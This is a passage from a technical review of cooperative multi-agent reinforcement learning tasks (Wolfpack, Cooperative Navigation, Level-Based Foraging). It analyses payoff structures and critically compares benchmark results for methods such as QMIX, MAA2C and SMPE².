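Each waiting hunter samples a radius of three to five cells. When it is the only hunter within that distance of the nearest prey, it moves at random until another hunter arrives or the prey moves away. This resembles a cooperative strategy from the 2017 game in which a wolf found the prey and waited.

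The greedy and teammate-aware rules come from an older task, the pursuit domain. In *Empirical Eval. of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain*, Barrett, Stone and Kraus (2011) used four predators that had to surround one prey as quickly as possible. In the version on the website of the Learning Agents Research Group at the University of Texas, the prey moves at random and has not learned to avoid the predators.

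In Wolfpack's open teams, a teammate stays for 25 to 35 steps, then leaves for 15 to 25 steps before it can return. Its type is resampled each time it enters, so what the learner previously inferred about it may no longer apply.

To check that the types call for different responses, the researchers trained learners with one type of teammate and tested them with the others. No learner did best with every type, not even one trained with all of them. Because the researchers rescaled the scores for each test teammate so that the worst learner got 0 and the best got 1, the comparison shows that the ranking of learners changes with the teammate, but not how much a mismatch reduces return.

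*Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) reused the nine types and the 0.5 penalty. In one experiment, the learner met the random type and all three waiting types only during testing.

### A position where the teammate's type matters

Suppose the learner is two cells west of a prey. One teammate, Cal, is directly north of the prey, and another, Dee, is three cells east of it. The learner can step next to the prey now and capture it with Cal, for a reward of 4. Or it can wait one step before moving in, which raises the reward to 6 if Dee arrives at the same time.

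Holding carries a risk. Assume that the prey has a 1 in 10 chance of escaping during the delay and otherwise stays where it is, and ignore discounting and any later rewards. Dee needs two steps west to reach the prey. If Dee is greedy, she will take them both. If she is random, she chooses each of her five actions with probability 1/5, so the probability that she takes both steps is 1/25. The learner's expected rewards are:

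| Dee's type | Move in now | Hold for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 4 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 |
| Random | 4 | 0.9 × (4 + 2/25) ≈ 3.7 |

The learner should hold if Dee is greedy and move in if she is random. If it is unsure which of the two she is, it should hold when the probability it assigns to greedy is above about 0.19. It should also hold if Dee is a greedy waiting hunter, because Cal is already close enough to the prey for her to approach.

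The learner can make this calculation only if it knows that Dee is there. Rahman and colleagues later added a version in which the learner sees only hunters and prey within three moves of itself, which covers at most 25 of the 100 cells. In this position it would see Cal and the prey but not Dee, who is five moves away, so it would have to estimate from memory whether she was coming.

### What the change of rules removed

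In the 2017 game, a wolf could always turn down cooperation and still earn something. In the ad hoc version, a hunter that reaches the prey alone earns nothing and pays a penalty. The effect is easiest to see at the last step of a hunt, when two hunters are each one move from the prey and can either approach or hold. If the prey stays still, the payoffs for that step are:

- both approach: 4 each;
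- one approaches alone: −0.5 for that hunter and 0 for the other;
- both hold: 0 each.

If approaching counts as cooperating, then R = 4, P = 0, S = −0.5 and T = 0. Greed has disappeared, because no outcome gives a higher reward than a joint capture. A little fear remains, but only because the penalty makes approaching alone worse than holding, so without the penalty there would be no dilemma. The step is technically a Stag Hunt, but a very mild one. Approaching has a higher expected reward than holding if the other hunter also approaches with a probability above 1/9, compared with 1/2 in the standard Stag Hunt above.

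The hunters still have some conflict of interest, since a hunter outside the capturing pack earns nothing and may prefer a capture that includes itself. But the teammates' policies are fixed, so they do not learn to exploit the learner or to abandon it for a better reward. This suits ad hoc teamwork, which assumes a shared goal from the start. The remaining difficulty is coordination. The learner must work out which prey a teammate is after, whether that teammate will join the capture, and when to move in. The task hardly tests willingness to cooperate, because it never offers a profitable lone capture. A learner that would desert its partner for one can therefore score just as well as a learner that would not.

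## Cooperative Navigation: covering separate destinations

In Cooperative Navigation, agents have to split up so that each covers a different destination, whereas in Level-Based Foraging and Wolfpack they often succeed by converging on the same target. Two agents that choose the same destination fail, even though either choice would have been fine had the other agent chosen differently.

Researchers use the name Cooperative Navigation for three different tasks. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original, in which agents move over a continuous plane. Many researchers call it Simple Spread, after the file simple_spread.py in the released code (*multiagent particle envs*). *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (Tacchetti, Song and colleagues, 2018) reduced the task to two agents on a small grid.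 Rahman and colleagues then built Penalised Cooperative Navigation, a version on a larger grid in which the learner sees only its surroundings and loses reward for arriving alone.

| | Simple Spread (2017) | Small grid (2018) | Penalised version (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Continuous plane | 6×6 grid | 12×12 grid |
| Agents | Any number, often 3 | 2 | Up to 5 |
| Destinations | As many as agents | 2 | 2 |
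| What an agent sees | Positions of all landmarks and agents | The whole arena | The learner sees a 5×5 square around itself |
| Reward | Higher the closer each landmark is to its nearest agent | +1 to both agents when both tiles are covered | +1 when both destinations are covered |
| Penalty | −1 per collision | None | −0.2 to the learner for arriving while the other destination is uncovered |

Returns on the three tasks are not comparable. The best possible return in Simple Spread is zero, whereas returns on the small grid are never negative.

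### Simple Spread

Agents in Simple Spread move in continuous space rather than on a grid. Each agent is a disc with a real-valued position and velocity, and it steers by accelerating. Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, the documentation for the version in the PettingZoo library, gives the default settings as three agents, three landmarks and 25 steps. At each step, an agent can push itself left, right, up or down, or do nothing.

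The basic reward at each step is

reward = −(sum over all landmarks of the distance to the nearest agent) − (number of collisions)

Two agents collide when the distance between them is less than the sum of their radii. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) omits the first minus sign from the reward formula, which would reward agents for staying away from the landmarks. However, the Farama Foundation's code subtracts the distances.

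Papoudakis and colleagues class this reward as dense, because agents receive informative feedback throughout the episode and not only when they succeed. Dense feedback can still leave agents without guidance until they have, in effect, divided the landmarks between them. Suppose landmark P is at position 0 on a line and landmark Q is at 1, with Ann at 0.2 and Bob at −0.5. Ann is the nearest agent to both landmarks, so the reward is −(0.2 + 0.8) = −1. If Bob moves towards P, the reward doesn't change until he is closer to it than Ann is. If Ann moves towards Q, her distance from P grows as much as her distance from Q shrinks, so the reward stays at −1 until she passes 0.5. Beyond that point Bob is the nearest agent to P, and every further step Ann takes towards Q raises the reward.

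Versions of the task differ in which agents are penalized for a collision. Lowe and colleagues described the reward for covering landmarks as collective but left unclear which agents receive the collision penalty. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, resolved the ambiguity using the released code, which first penalizes the colliding agents and then spreads the penalty over the whole team. PettingZoo instead gives each agent a weighted average of a global and a local reward, with both weights set to 0.5 by default. The global reward is the negative sum of landmark distances, and the local reward is −1 for each collision that involves the agent.

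Suppose Ann and Bob collide while a third agent, Cal, is elsewhere, and the landmark distances add up to 1.2. Under PettingZoo's default, Ann and Bob each receive 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.1, while Cal receives −0.6. Under the formula above, all three would receive −2.2. The default therefore lacks the common reward that a Dec-POMDP requires. Setting the local weight to zero restores a common reward but also removes the collision penalty.

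A single return also doesn't show how well a team did on distance and collisions separately, so Lowe and colleagues' separate figures for each are useful. With three agents, their method averaged 0.209 collisions per episode against 0.375 for independent learners, while the two methods' distances from the landmarks differed by only about 5%.

Each agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of all landmarks and teammates, so Papoudakis and colleagues treat the task as fully observable. Strictly speaking, it is not, because an agent does not observe its teammates' velocities and cannot tell from one observation which way they are moving, though memory may not help in practice. In a newer version, Farama Foundation added settings that limit how many neighbouring agents and landmarks each agent observes. According to Farama Foundation's *MPE*, the maintained environments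 also include minor fixes to OpenAI's original actions, rewards and observations, so the same method may score differently on the two code bases.

### Two agents and two tiles

Tacchetti and colleagues used a version without physics. Two agents start at random positions on a 6×6 grid with two randomly placed tiles, and each can move in four directions or stay still. Both agents receive +1 whenever they cover both tiles. Every episode lasts 20 steps, a length they chose to encourage "a swift resolution of the underlying assignment problem".

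The assignment problem is to decide which agent covers which destination. In its simplest form, Ann and Bob each pick one of two tiles without conferring and stick to it. They succeed if they pick different tiles and get nothing if they pick the same one. There are two equally good solutions, and if both agents choose at random, they reach one of them with probability 1/2. The chance of success falls quickly in larger teams. When *n* agents choose among *n* destinations at random, they all choose differently with probability n!/n^n, which is 22% for three agents and 1.5% for six.

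Positions on the grid can break the tie, but they do so in more than one way. Suppose Ann is one step from tile P and three from tile Q, while Bob is two steps from P and six from Q. If both agents go to their nearest tile, they both go to P. Two other rules would each solve the problem:

- Closest agent first: whoever is closest to any tile takes it, and the other agent takes what is left. Ann goes to P and Bob to Q.
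- Fastest pairing: the agents choose the division that covers both tiles soonest. Ann goes to Q and Bob to P.

The outcome depends on whether they use the same rule:

| | Bob: closest agent first | Bob: fastest pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: closest agent first | Both tiles covered at step 6 | Both go to P |
| Ann: fastest pairing | Both go to Q | Both tiles covered at step 3 |

A team does better when all its agents use fastest pairing than when they all use closest agent first. If the agents collect the reward at every step from then on, each earns 18 over the episode with fastest pairing, compared with 15 with closest agent first. But an agent that uses fastest pairing does badly with a partner that uses the other rule, at least until one of them changes course, so a learner joining an unfamiliar teammate needs to find out which rule the teammate follows.

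Agents that can see each other can resolve a clash over a destination if exactly one of them switches. If Ann and Bob notice that they are heading for the same tile and both switch, they clash again at the other one. If each switches independently with probability 1/2, there is a 1/2 chance that exactly one does, so they need two attempts on average. Each failed attempt uses up steps, so in a short episode agents do better if they settle early who goes where.

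Some experiments keep the name but remove this problem by assigning each agent a destination from the start. In *CM3* (2018), which uses a version of Simple Spread, each agent's reward is the negative of its distance to its own landmark. Agents still have to avoid collisions, each of which lowers both agents' rewards by 1. One layout makes this harder by starting four agents in the corners of a square and giving each the landmark in the opposite corner, so that their direct routes cross in the middle. A high score on this task shows that agents can share space, but not that they can divide up destinations.

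### Predicting what trained agents will do

Tacchetti and colleagues used the small grid mainly to compare models that predict agents' actions. They first trained a population of four agents, drawing two at random for each episode, so an agent sometimes played with a copy of itself. The agents had memory but shared no network weights and had no communication channel. Since each had to work with all four, they had to develop compatible ways of dividing the tiles. This is still joint training, because the partners were all learning together.

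The researchers then recorded 500,000 episodes of the trained agents playing and used them to train models that predict each agent's next action. They scored the models on 2,500 new episodes by the average number of steps before the first wrong prediction for any agent. Their model represents the agents and tiles as nodes in a graph and keeps a memory of the relations among them. They compared it with a version without memory, a version without links between different entities, two earlier graph-based models, and a standard recurrent network.

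All the models scored similarly on Cooperative Navigation, which Tacchetti and colleagues expected because it is "a rather simple environment". The new model outperformed both earlier ones on the study's other two games. In the Coin Game, agents must work out from each other's behaviour which coins are valuable. In a grid version of Stag Hunt, they can collect apples alone or capture a stag together.

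Cooperative Navigation was thus a poor test for telling these models apart. The models learned from agents that had already settled how to divide the tiles, and each of those agents presumably just walks to its tile and stays there. Prediction is harder at the start of an episode with a new partner, when the learner has seen no moves and does not know the partner's rule, so the result does not show that the assignment problem is trivial for an unfamiliar pair.

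### The cost of arriving alone

In Penalised Cooperative Navigation, Rahman and colleagues made it harder to know what teammates are doing by letting the learner see only 25 of the 144 cells. From one destination, it can see the other only if the two are within two cells of each other horizontally and vertically. Even if the destinations were placed uniformly at random, this would happen at most 17% of the time, because at most 24 of the other 143 cells are in view. The researchers also often place the destinations far apart. Once two agents have covered both, a new pair replaces them.

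Suppose the learner is next to a destination and has one step left to play. It can enter or stay out. If *p* is the probability that a teammate will be covering the other destination, the expected reward for entering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.2) = 1.2p − 0.2

Staying out earns nothing, so the learner should enter if 1.2*p* is greater than 0.2, or *p* is above 1/6. On average, entering would lose 0.08 at *p* = 0.1 and gain 0.4 at *p* = 0.5.

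The small grid has no penalty, so entering is worthwhile at any probability above zero and the learner would not need to estimate *p*. A penalty of *c* raises the threshold to c / (1 + c), so a penalty of 1 would require a probability above 1/2. With the actual penalty of 0.2, the threshold is 1/6, and a rough estimate is often enough. The threshold at the last step of a Wolfpack hunt was lower, at 1/9, because the reward for success is larger relative to the penalty.

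With more than two agents, the learner has to consider every teammate who might cover the other destination. Suppose two unseen teammates each have an independent 10% chance of being there. Neither chance is high enough by itself to justify entering, but the probability that at least one teammate is there is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, just above the threshold. Overlooking a single teammate can therefore lead the learner to choose the wrong action.

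### When the learner can wait

Before the last step, the learner can also wait outside and enter later. Staying outside is then no longer worth zero, so the threshold rises.

Suppose a teammate will certainly be on the other destination one step from now and will stay there, but may arrive a step earlier. Let *p* be the probability that it arrives early enough for the learner to enter now without a penalty, and let *d* be the cost of getting the reward one step later. Assume also that the learner pays the penalty only once, on arrival. Its expected rewards are:

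- enter now: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (1 − d − 0.2);
- wait one step: 1 − d.

Entering now is better if *p* is greater than 0.2 / (0.2 + d):

| Cost of a one-step delay | Enter now if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.17 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a reward of 1 by one step reduces its value by 0.01, so the learner should wait unless it is almost sure that its teammate is there. The actual loss is somewhat larger, because a delay also postpones every later pair of destinations. If waiting would lose the whole reward, the loss is 1 and the threshold is again 1/6.

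How much reward the learner loses by waiting depends on the teammate's type. The learner loses little if the teammate stays on its destination until someone joins it. If the teammate wanders off after a moment, even a short delay can lose nearly the whole reward, so the learner should take more risks. Waiting fails altogether if the teammate also holds back until it sees someone on the other destination, because both can wait until the episode ends. In that case, the learner would do better to go first and accept the penalty.

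The learner usually has to judge when to enter its destination without seeing its teammate arrive at the other one. Suppose it saw the teammate set off four steps ago on a seven-step journey. If the teammate has kept going, it will arrive in three more steps, and the learner should time its own entry to match. A reactive policy cannot do this because it cannot count the steps since the teammate left.

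## Comparing methods that train the whole team together

A team that trains together can settle on its own conventions, so its members do not have to guess what kind of partner they have. The usual reference for comparing ways to train such a team is the benchmark that Papoudakis and colleagues released in 2020 and published in final form in 2021. They ran nine methods on 25 tasks, with five random seeds for each combination. Seven of the tasks are configurations of Level-Based Foraging, one is Simple Spread, and none uses Wolfpack. Most of the rest are matrix games, StarCraft battles and simulated warehouses.

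### Three families of methods

| Family | Methods | What training adds to each agent's own experience |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | IQL, IA2C, IPPO | Nothing |
| Centralised critics | MADDPG, COMA, MAA2C, MAPPO | A critic that sees information from the whole team |
| Value decomposition | VDN, QMIX | A team value built from the agents' individual values |

In independent learning, each agent learns separately, as the wolves in the 2017 version of Wolfpack did. IQL, like the wolves' deep Q-networks, estimates the return of each action, called its Q-value, and usually picks the action with the highest Q-value. IA2C and IPPO are actor-critic methods, which train an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate the expected return. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, training makes that action more likely. IPPO also limits how far each update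 can move the policy, so it can use each batch of experience several times.

Agents need the critic only during training, so it can use information that they will not have later. MAA2C and MAPPO are IA2C and IPPO with a critic that takes the full state as input. The critics in MADDPG and COMA also take every agent's action as input. COMA uses these actions to estimate how much one agent contributed. It takes the value of what the team did and subtracts the average value over the actions that agent could have chosen, weighted by its policy, with its teammates' actions unchanged. Suppose Ann and Bob load a food item together for a reward of 1, and any other action by Ann would have earned nothing. If Ann's policy loads with probability 0.25, the average is 0.25, and COMA credits her action with 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

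Value decomposition trains a single Q-value for the whole team but builds it from individual ones. VDN adds them up:

Q_total = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n

QMIX combines them with a neural network *f*, called the mixing network:

Q_total = f(Q_1, …, Q_n), with ∂Q_total/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent *i*

The condition means that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can therefore pick its own best action, and together these actions maximise the team's value. VDN also satisfies the condition, because its team value is the sum of the agents' values.

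The difference matters when agents have to load together. Suppose Ann and Bob stand beside a food that needs both of them, and they earn 1 if both load and 0 otherwise. If waiting is worth 0 to each, then loading must also be worth 0 to each, because loading alone earns nothing. VDN's estimate for joint loading would then be 0 instead of 1. If all four combinations of actions are equally common, VDN's closest fit is 0.75 for joint loading, 0.25 for loading alone and −0.25 for joint waiting. Both agents still correctly choose to load, despite the errors in these values. QMIX can represent the rewards exactly, for example by taking the smaller of the two individual values.

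Neither method can exactly represent the assignment problem in Cooperative Navigation. Ann's better tile depends on which tile Bob chooses, but the condition on *f* requires one of her tiles to be at least as good as the other whatever Bob does. A team may still settle on one of the two good ways to divide the tiles, but some of its value estimates will be wrong.

### Ten times as many steps for some methods

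IQL, MADDPG, VDN and QMIX are off-policy methods, which store past experience in a replay buffer and keep learning from it after the agents' policies have changed. The other five are on-policy methods, which learn from games played with the current policies and then discard those games. On Level-Based Foraging and Simple Spread, Papoudakis and colleagues trained the on-policy methods for 20 million steps and the off-policy methods for 2 million. They considered this fair because on-policy methods need more experience but are not generally slower to train if the simulator is fast.

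Later measurements support their reasoning about computing time. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks*, trained all their methods for 10 million steps on foraging tasks. MAA2C took about an hour on average and QMIX about eight. At those speeds, 20 million steps of MAA2C would take about two hours and 2 million steps of QMIX about an hour and a half. Part of the gap comes from the software, which ran ten games in parallel for MAA2C and one at a time for QMIX. The 2021 scores are a reasonable guide when simulated experience is quick to generate, but a poor one for physical robots, where ten times as many steps could mean ten times as many days of operation.

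### What the 2021 scores show

Papoudakis and colleagues tested each team at 41 points during training, for 100 episodes each time. Their main score is the average return over five seeds, taken at the test point where that average was highest. The best possible score is 1 in Level-Based Foraging, for a team that always collects all the food, and 0 in Simple Spread.

| Task | IQL | IA2C | MAA2C | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
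|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8x8-2p-2f-c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 10x10-3p-3f | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10x10-3p-3f-2s | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 15x15-3p-5f | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 15x15-4p-3f | 0.54 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 15x15-4p-5f | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Simple Spread | −132.6 | −134.4 | −129.9 | −133.5 | −131.0 | −126.6 |

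Six of the nine methods, including IPPO, score 1.00 on 8x8-2p-2f-c, so that task can no longer be used to rank those six. On 15x15-4p-5f, the nine methods' scores range from 0.12 to 0.95. COMA and MADDPG do badly on all the foraging tasks and never exceed 0.17 on a 15×15 grid. On Simple Spread, QMIX has the best score, but MAA2C's is not significantly different. All the methods except MADDPG (−141.7) and COMA (−204.3) score within eight points of one another there.

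Papoudakis and colleagues write that on most tasks outside the warehouse, "VDN and QMIX outperform or at least match the highest returns". For foraging, however, their table shows this only on the two tasks with an 8×8 grid. On the three 15×15 grids, neither method's return exceeds 0.38, while MAA2C's is always at least 0.87.

The tenfold difference in steps doesn't seem to explain this, because IQL had the same 2 million steps as VDN and QMIX and also learned from a replay buffer. Over the seven foraging tasks, VDN beat IQL on two and lost to it on three, while QMIX beat it on two and lost on four. On 15x15-4p-3f, IQL scored 0.54, against 0.38 for VDN and 0.15 for QMIX. Building a team value gave no consistent advantage over learning independently. The praise fits the StarCraft tasks better, where at least one of VDN and QMIX was usually among the best methods.

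Papoudakis and colleagues also infer that a sum of individual values is apparently enough to describe the team's value, since VDN and QMIX had similar foraging scores. The results on the 8×8 tasks cannot support this inference, because an inexact sum can still lead to the right actions, as in the loading example. The results on the hardest grids cannot support it either, because both methods mostly failed there.

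### Is walking to the food enough?

Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that independent methods do so well because foraging often needs little coordination. An agent can do well by going to a food item, especially one with other agents nearby, and trying to load it until it disappears. This policy is also hard to improve on because agents rarely find a better joint plan by chance.

The close match between IA2C and MAA2C is consistent with this. They differ only in whether the critic receives the full state, and their scores are within 0.02 of each other on all seven foraging tasks. Agents see the whole grid in five of those tasks, so a central critic has no extra information there. The match is more informative on the other two, where agents have restricted views.

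This explanation fits the two cooperative-only tasks less well, because two agents that each go to the nearest food could end up waiting at different ones. Agents that score 1.00 must have learned to choose the same food. Training together gives them ample chance to develop a simple convention for this, such as starting with the food closest to one corner of the grid. The benchmark does not include a scripted agent that only walks to the nearest food and loads, so readers cannot tell from its tables how much of a high score comes from that habit.

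### The effect of choosing settings on one task

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate and the size of its networks. Papoudakis and colleagues searched for good settings on one task per environment and used the best ones on all the others. For foraging they searched on 15x15-3p-5f, where no off-policy method scored more than 0.17 even with the best settings found. For these methods they were therefore comparing mostly failed runs, with three seeds each, and may have picked settings largely by luck. VDN and QMIX might have done better on the other foraging tasks with settings chosen on a different task.

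The settings for Simple Spread came from Speaker-Listener, a task in which one agent that cannot move tells another which landmark to visit. Speaker-Listener requires communication, but only one agent moves, so the agents don't have to divide landmarks among themselves.

The search also determined whether agents had memory. On foraging, it selected recurrent networks for IQL, IA2C, MAA2C, VDN and QMIX, but reactive networks, which have no memory, for IPPO and MAPPO. Agents see the whole grid in 15x15-3p-5f, so there was little reason to favour memory. When the researchers restricted the agents' view on the 8×8 cooperative-only task, IPPO fell from 1.00 to 0.78 and MAPPO to 0.85, while IA2C and MAA2C stayed at 1.00.

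Another result in the same paper casts doubt on the obvious explanation for IPPO's lower score, its lack of memory. In the main experiments, all agents in a team shared one network, which received the agent's identity as an extra input. The researchers repeated the experiments with a separate network for each agent and searched for settings again. This time IPPO used a recurrent network on foraging but scored only 0.83 on the task with the restricted view, so memory alone did not bring it level with IA2C.

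Separate networks generally did worse than a shared one on the hardest grid, where MAA2C fell from 0.95 to 0.76 and MAPPO from 0.70 to 0.45. A shared network learns from every agent's experience, which helps when rewards are rare. The results for value-based methods with separate networks are unreliable. On 10x10-3p-3f, VDN's reported average return over training is 0.80, which is impossible because its reported maximum is 0.39. IQL and QMIX have the same problem on several foraging tasks.

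### Harder tasks and equal training in 2025

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared eleven methods. They kept QMIX, COMA, MAA2C and MAPPO from the earlier benchmark and added seven more:

- QPLEX, a more flexible form of value decomposition;
- HAPPO and MAT-DEC, two actor-critic methods, the second of which uses a transformer;
- EMC, MASER, EOI and CDS, which give agents extra rewards to encourage exploration or varied behaviour.

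The researchers left out the independent methods, so their results cannot show whether IA2C's success carries over to harder tasks. Each method trained for 10 million steps on foraging and Simple Spread, again with five seeds. The researchers used the software's default settings or those from each method's original paper, without searching for better ones. They report finding no significant differences in performance in preliminary tests.

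All seven foraging tasks use the cooperative-only setting and restrict the agents' view:

| Agents | Grid | Foods | Sight range | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12×12 | 2 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 8×8 | 2 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 9×9 | 2 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 11×11 | 2 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 20×20 | 3 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
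| 7 | 30×30 | 4 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 25×25 | 5 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

In 2021, no method had learned a cooperative-only task with three or more agents. MAA2C and QMIX have now almost solved one on an 8×8 grid. MAA2C trained for half as many steps as in the 2021 benchmark, so longer training cannot explain its success. The earlier paper does not specify which grids were used, so the earlier failures may have been on larger grids.

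Scores depend heavily on grid size. QMIX drops from 0.94 on the 8×8 grid to 0.00 on the 9×9 grid, and on the 11×11 grid every method except QMIX scores 0.00. A rough calculation helps explain the drop by showing how a slightly larger grid can leave agents with almost no successes to learn from. If three untrained agents were placed in random cells at each step and chose random actions, all three would be beside the same food and load it about once in a million steps on the 8×8 grid, or ten times in a whole training run. This would happen about five times on the 9×9 grid and once or twice on the 11×11 grid. These figures are only a guide, because real agents move from cell to cell and their policies change as they learn.

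The averages also hide large differences between runs. QPLEX scores 0.60 ± 0.49 on the 9×9 grid, probably because it solved the task in some runs and learned nothing in the others. Three runs that score 1 and two that score 0 would give that mean and standard deviation, although the paper describes the 0.49 as a 75% confidence interval.

### Why larger teams scored higher

MAA2C scores 0.78 with five agents on a 20×20 grid but 0.00 with three on an 11×11 grid, which seems odd. The name "cooperative-only" is misleading for large teams, because a food has only four neighbouring cells and so at most four agents can load it at once. Papoudakis and colleagues therefore recommend this setting for no more than four agents.

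Tasks with five to eight agents must therefore require fewer than the whole team. If each food's level is the sum of the three lowest agent levels, as in one 2026 paper on foraging, any three agents can load any food. Sometimes a single agent is enough. The example configuration in *lb foraging*, the environment's code repository, allows agent levels up to 3, so a team could have levels 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3. Every food would then have level 3, and either level-3 agent could load it alone. The high scores on large grids are evidence that agents can search a wide area and gather in small groups, but not that five or more agents can act at the same moment.

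### Which rankings changed

MAA2C leads on the large foraging grids in both benchmarks. QMIX still scored almost nothing on these grids in 2025, despite having five times as many steps as in 2021. This is further evidence that the tenfold difference in steps was not the main reason for its earlier failures. With two agents on a 12×12 grid, however, QPLEX and QMIX both beat MAA2C. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that value decomposition does worse as the number of agents grows, but their foraging tasks don't isolate that effect because the grid size, sight range and number of foods also change.

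The order on Simple Spread changed much more:

| Agents | QMIX | QPLEX | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1,278 | −767 | −1,177 | −1,190 | −971 | −809 |
| 5 | −2,531 | −1,801 | −2,003 | −2,313 | −1,910 | −1,642 |
| 8 | −6,414 | −13,260 | −6,249 | −5,962 | −5,926 | −6,251 |

QMIX had the best score with three agents in 2021, but came tenth out of eleven with four or five agents in 2025. COMA was last by a wide margin in 2021, but beat QMIX with every team size in 2025. QPLEX did best with four agents but very poorly with eight, where its results also varied greatly between runs.

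More agents are only one possible cause, since the amount of training and the settings also changed. QMIX, COMA, MAA2C and MAPPO also used separate networks for each agent in the four- and five-agent tasks, while most of the other methods used shared ones. The returns are not comparable with those from 2021. The best four-agent score is about six times as far from zero as the best three-agent score, too large a difference to come from one extra agent and landmark.

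EMC, MASER and EOI, which reward exploration, all scored 0.00 on the three-agent 8×8 foraging task, even though they had performed well on StarCraft or simulated football and might be expected to help most when rewards are rare. EOI is built on MAA2C, which scored 0.98 without it. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that EMC and MASER failed because they derive their extra rewards from estimated Q-values, which are misleading when agents have hardly ever succeeded. That is plausible, but settings taken from other games may also have hurt these methods' performance.

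### Learning to infer what teammates see

Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2025) soon reported in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* that their method, SMPE², fully solves the previously unsolved three-agent task on the 11×11 grid, as well as the 9×9 task. Two of the researchers had also worked on the extended benchmark.

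SMPE² adds two things to MAA2C: a belief about what the agent cannot see, and a reward for exploring. Each agent forms and uses its belief as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the agent's current observation into a belief, which in foraging is a list of 32 numbers.
2. During training, a decoder network tries to reconstruct the teammates' observations from this belief.
3. A filter gives each feature of those observations a weight between 0 and 1, so that the agent is not penalised for failing to predict things that are useless or impossible to infer.
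4. The agent's policy chooses an action from its belief and its history of observations and actions.

If *o* is what the teammates observe, *ô* is the reconstruction and *w* is the filter, training reduces the squared difference

‖w · o − w · ô‖²

Setting every weight to zero would make this difference zero without teaching the agent anything, so another term rewards large weights. A second critic, which receives the filtered observations, trains the filter to keep information that helps predict the team's future reward. After training, the agents don't need the decoder, the filter or either critic, and they never communicate.

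The exploration reward depends on how often the agent has had a similar belief. If this is the *n*th time, the agent receives

team reward + β / √n

With β = 0.1, the value used in foraging, an agent earns an extra 0.1 the first time it forms a given belief and 0.01 the hundredth time. This bonus is large at first, since a perfect foraging episode earns only 1, and fades as the agent explores. Kontogiannis and colleagues call the exploration adversarial because an agent that finds something new also gives its teammates a harder target to predict. The teammates' encoders then learn from a wider range of situations, which helps the team.

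### How much the beliefs contribute

The SMPE² experiments used six seeds and 10 million steps on foraging and Simple Spread. They compared SMPE² with seven other methods, including MAA2C, MAPPO, EMC, MASER and EOI, on six cooperative-only foraging tasks. None of the seven earned any reward on the two 11×11 tasks. The comparison left out QMIX, which had scored 0.08 on one of the 11×11 tasks, and QPLEX, which had roughly tied with MAA2C on the 9×9 grid. Neither result comes close to solving the task, so including these two methods would probably not have changed the winner on those tasks.

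Kontogiannis and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the exploration reward, agents failed completely on hard foraging tasks even though they still formed beliefs. This fits the rough calculation above, since a good estimate of where teammates are helps little if agents have never discovered what to do together. Performance was also worse when the exploration reward was based on new observations instead of new beliefs, so the beliefs seem to help partly by guiding exploration. The method can also be built on MAPPO instead of MAA2C. That version almost solved the 9×9 task, on which MAPPO alone did very poorly.

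One example from a trained team shows what an agent may learn to infer. Three agents must load the same food together, and each sees only four cells in every direction. Agents 1 and 2 can see each other but not that food, and agent 3 is already waiting near it. Agent 1's filter gives high weights to the position and level of agent 3, which it needs to find, but a weight of only 0.05 to the horizontal position of agent 2, which it can already see. This example was chosen to illustrate the filters, so it does not show how often agents' beliefs are right.

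Another test measured how similar the agents' beliefs were. Given a belief, a simple classifier identified which of three agents held it with 57.5% accuracy, compared with 99.3% when the researchers removed a term that keeps beliefs close to a common distribution. Similar beliefs may help agents coordinate, but agents can also share a mistaken belief.

On Simple Spread with three, four, five and eight agents, SMPE² without the exploration reward beat MAA2C, COMA, MAPPO and ATM, a transformer-based method. Kontogiannis and colleagues attribute this to better beliefs about the unobserved state, which help agents keep track of the available landmarks. However, agents in this task can already see almost everything except their teammates' velocities. Predicting teammates' observations may instead have helped the networks learn useful features of what the agents could already see.

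The gains require little computing time. On the two-agent 12×12 foraging task, SMPE² trained in 1 hour 13 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for MAA2C and more than 29 hours for EMC.

Joint training has therefore solved cooperative-only foraging with three agents, at least on grids of up to 11×11. At most four agents can load one food together, and neither 2025 paper includes a four-agent task.

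## Comparing methods for one agent in a changing team

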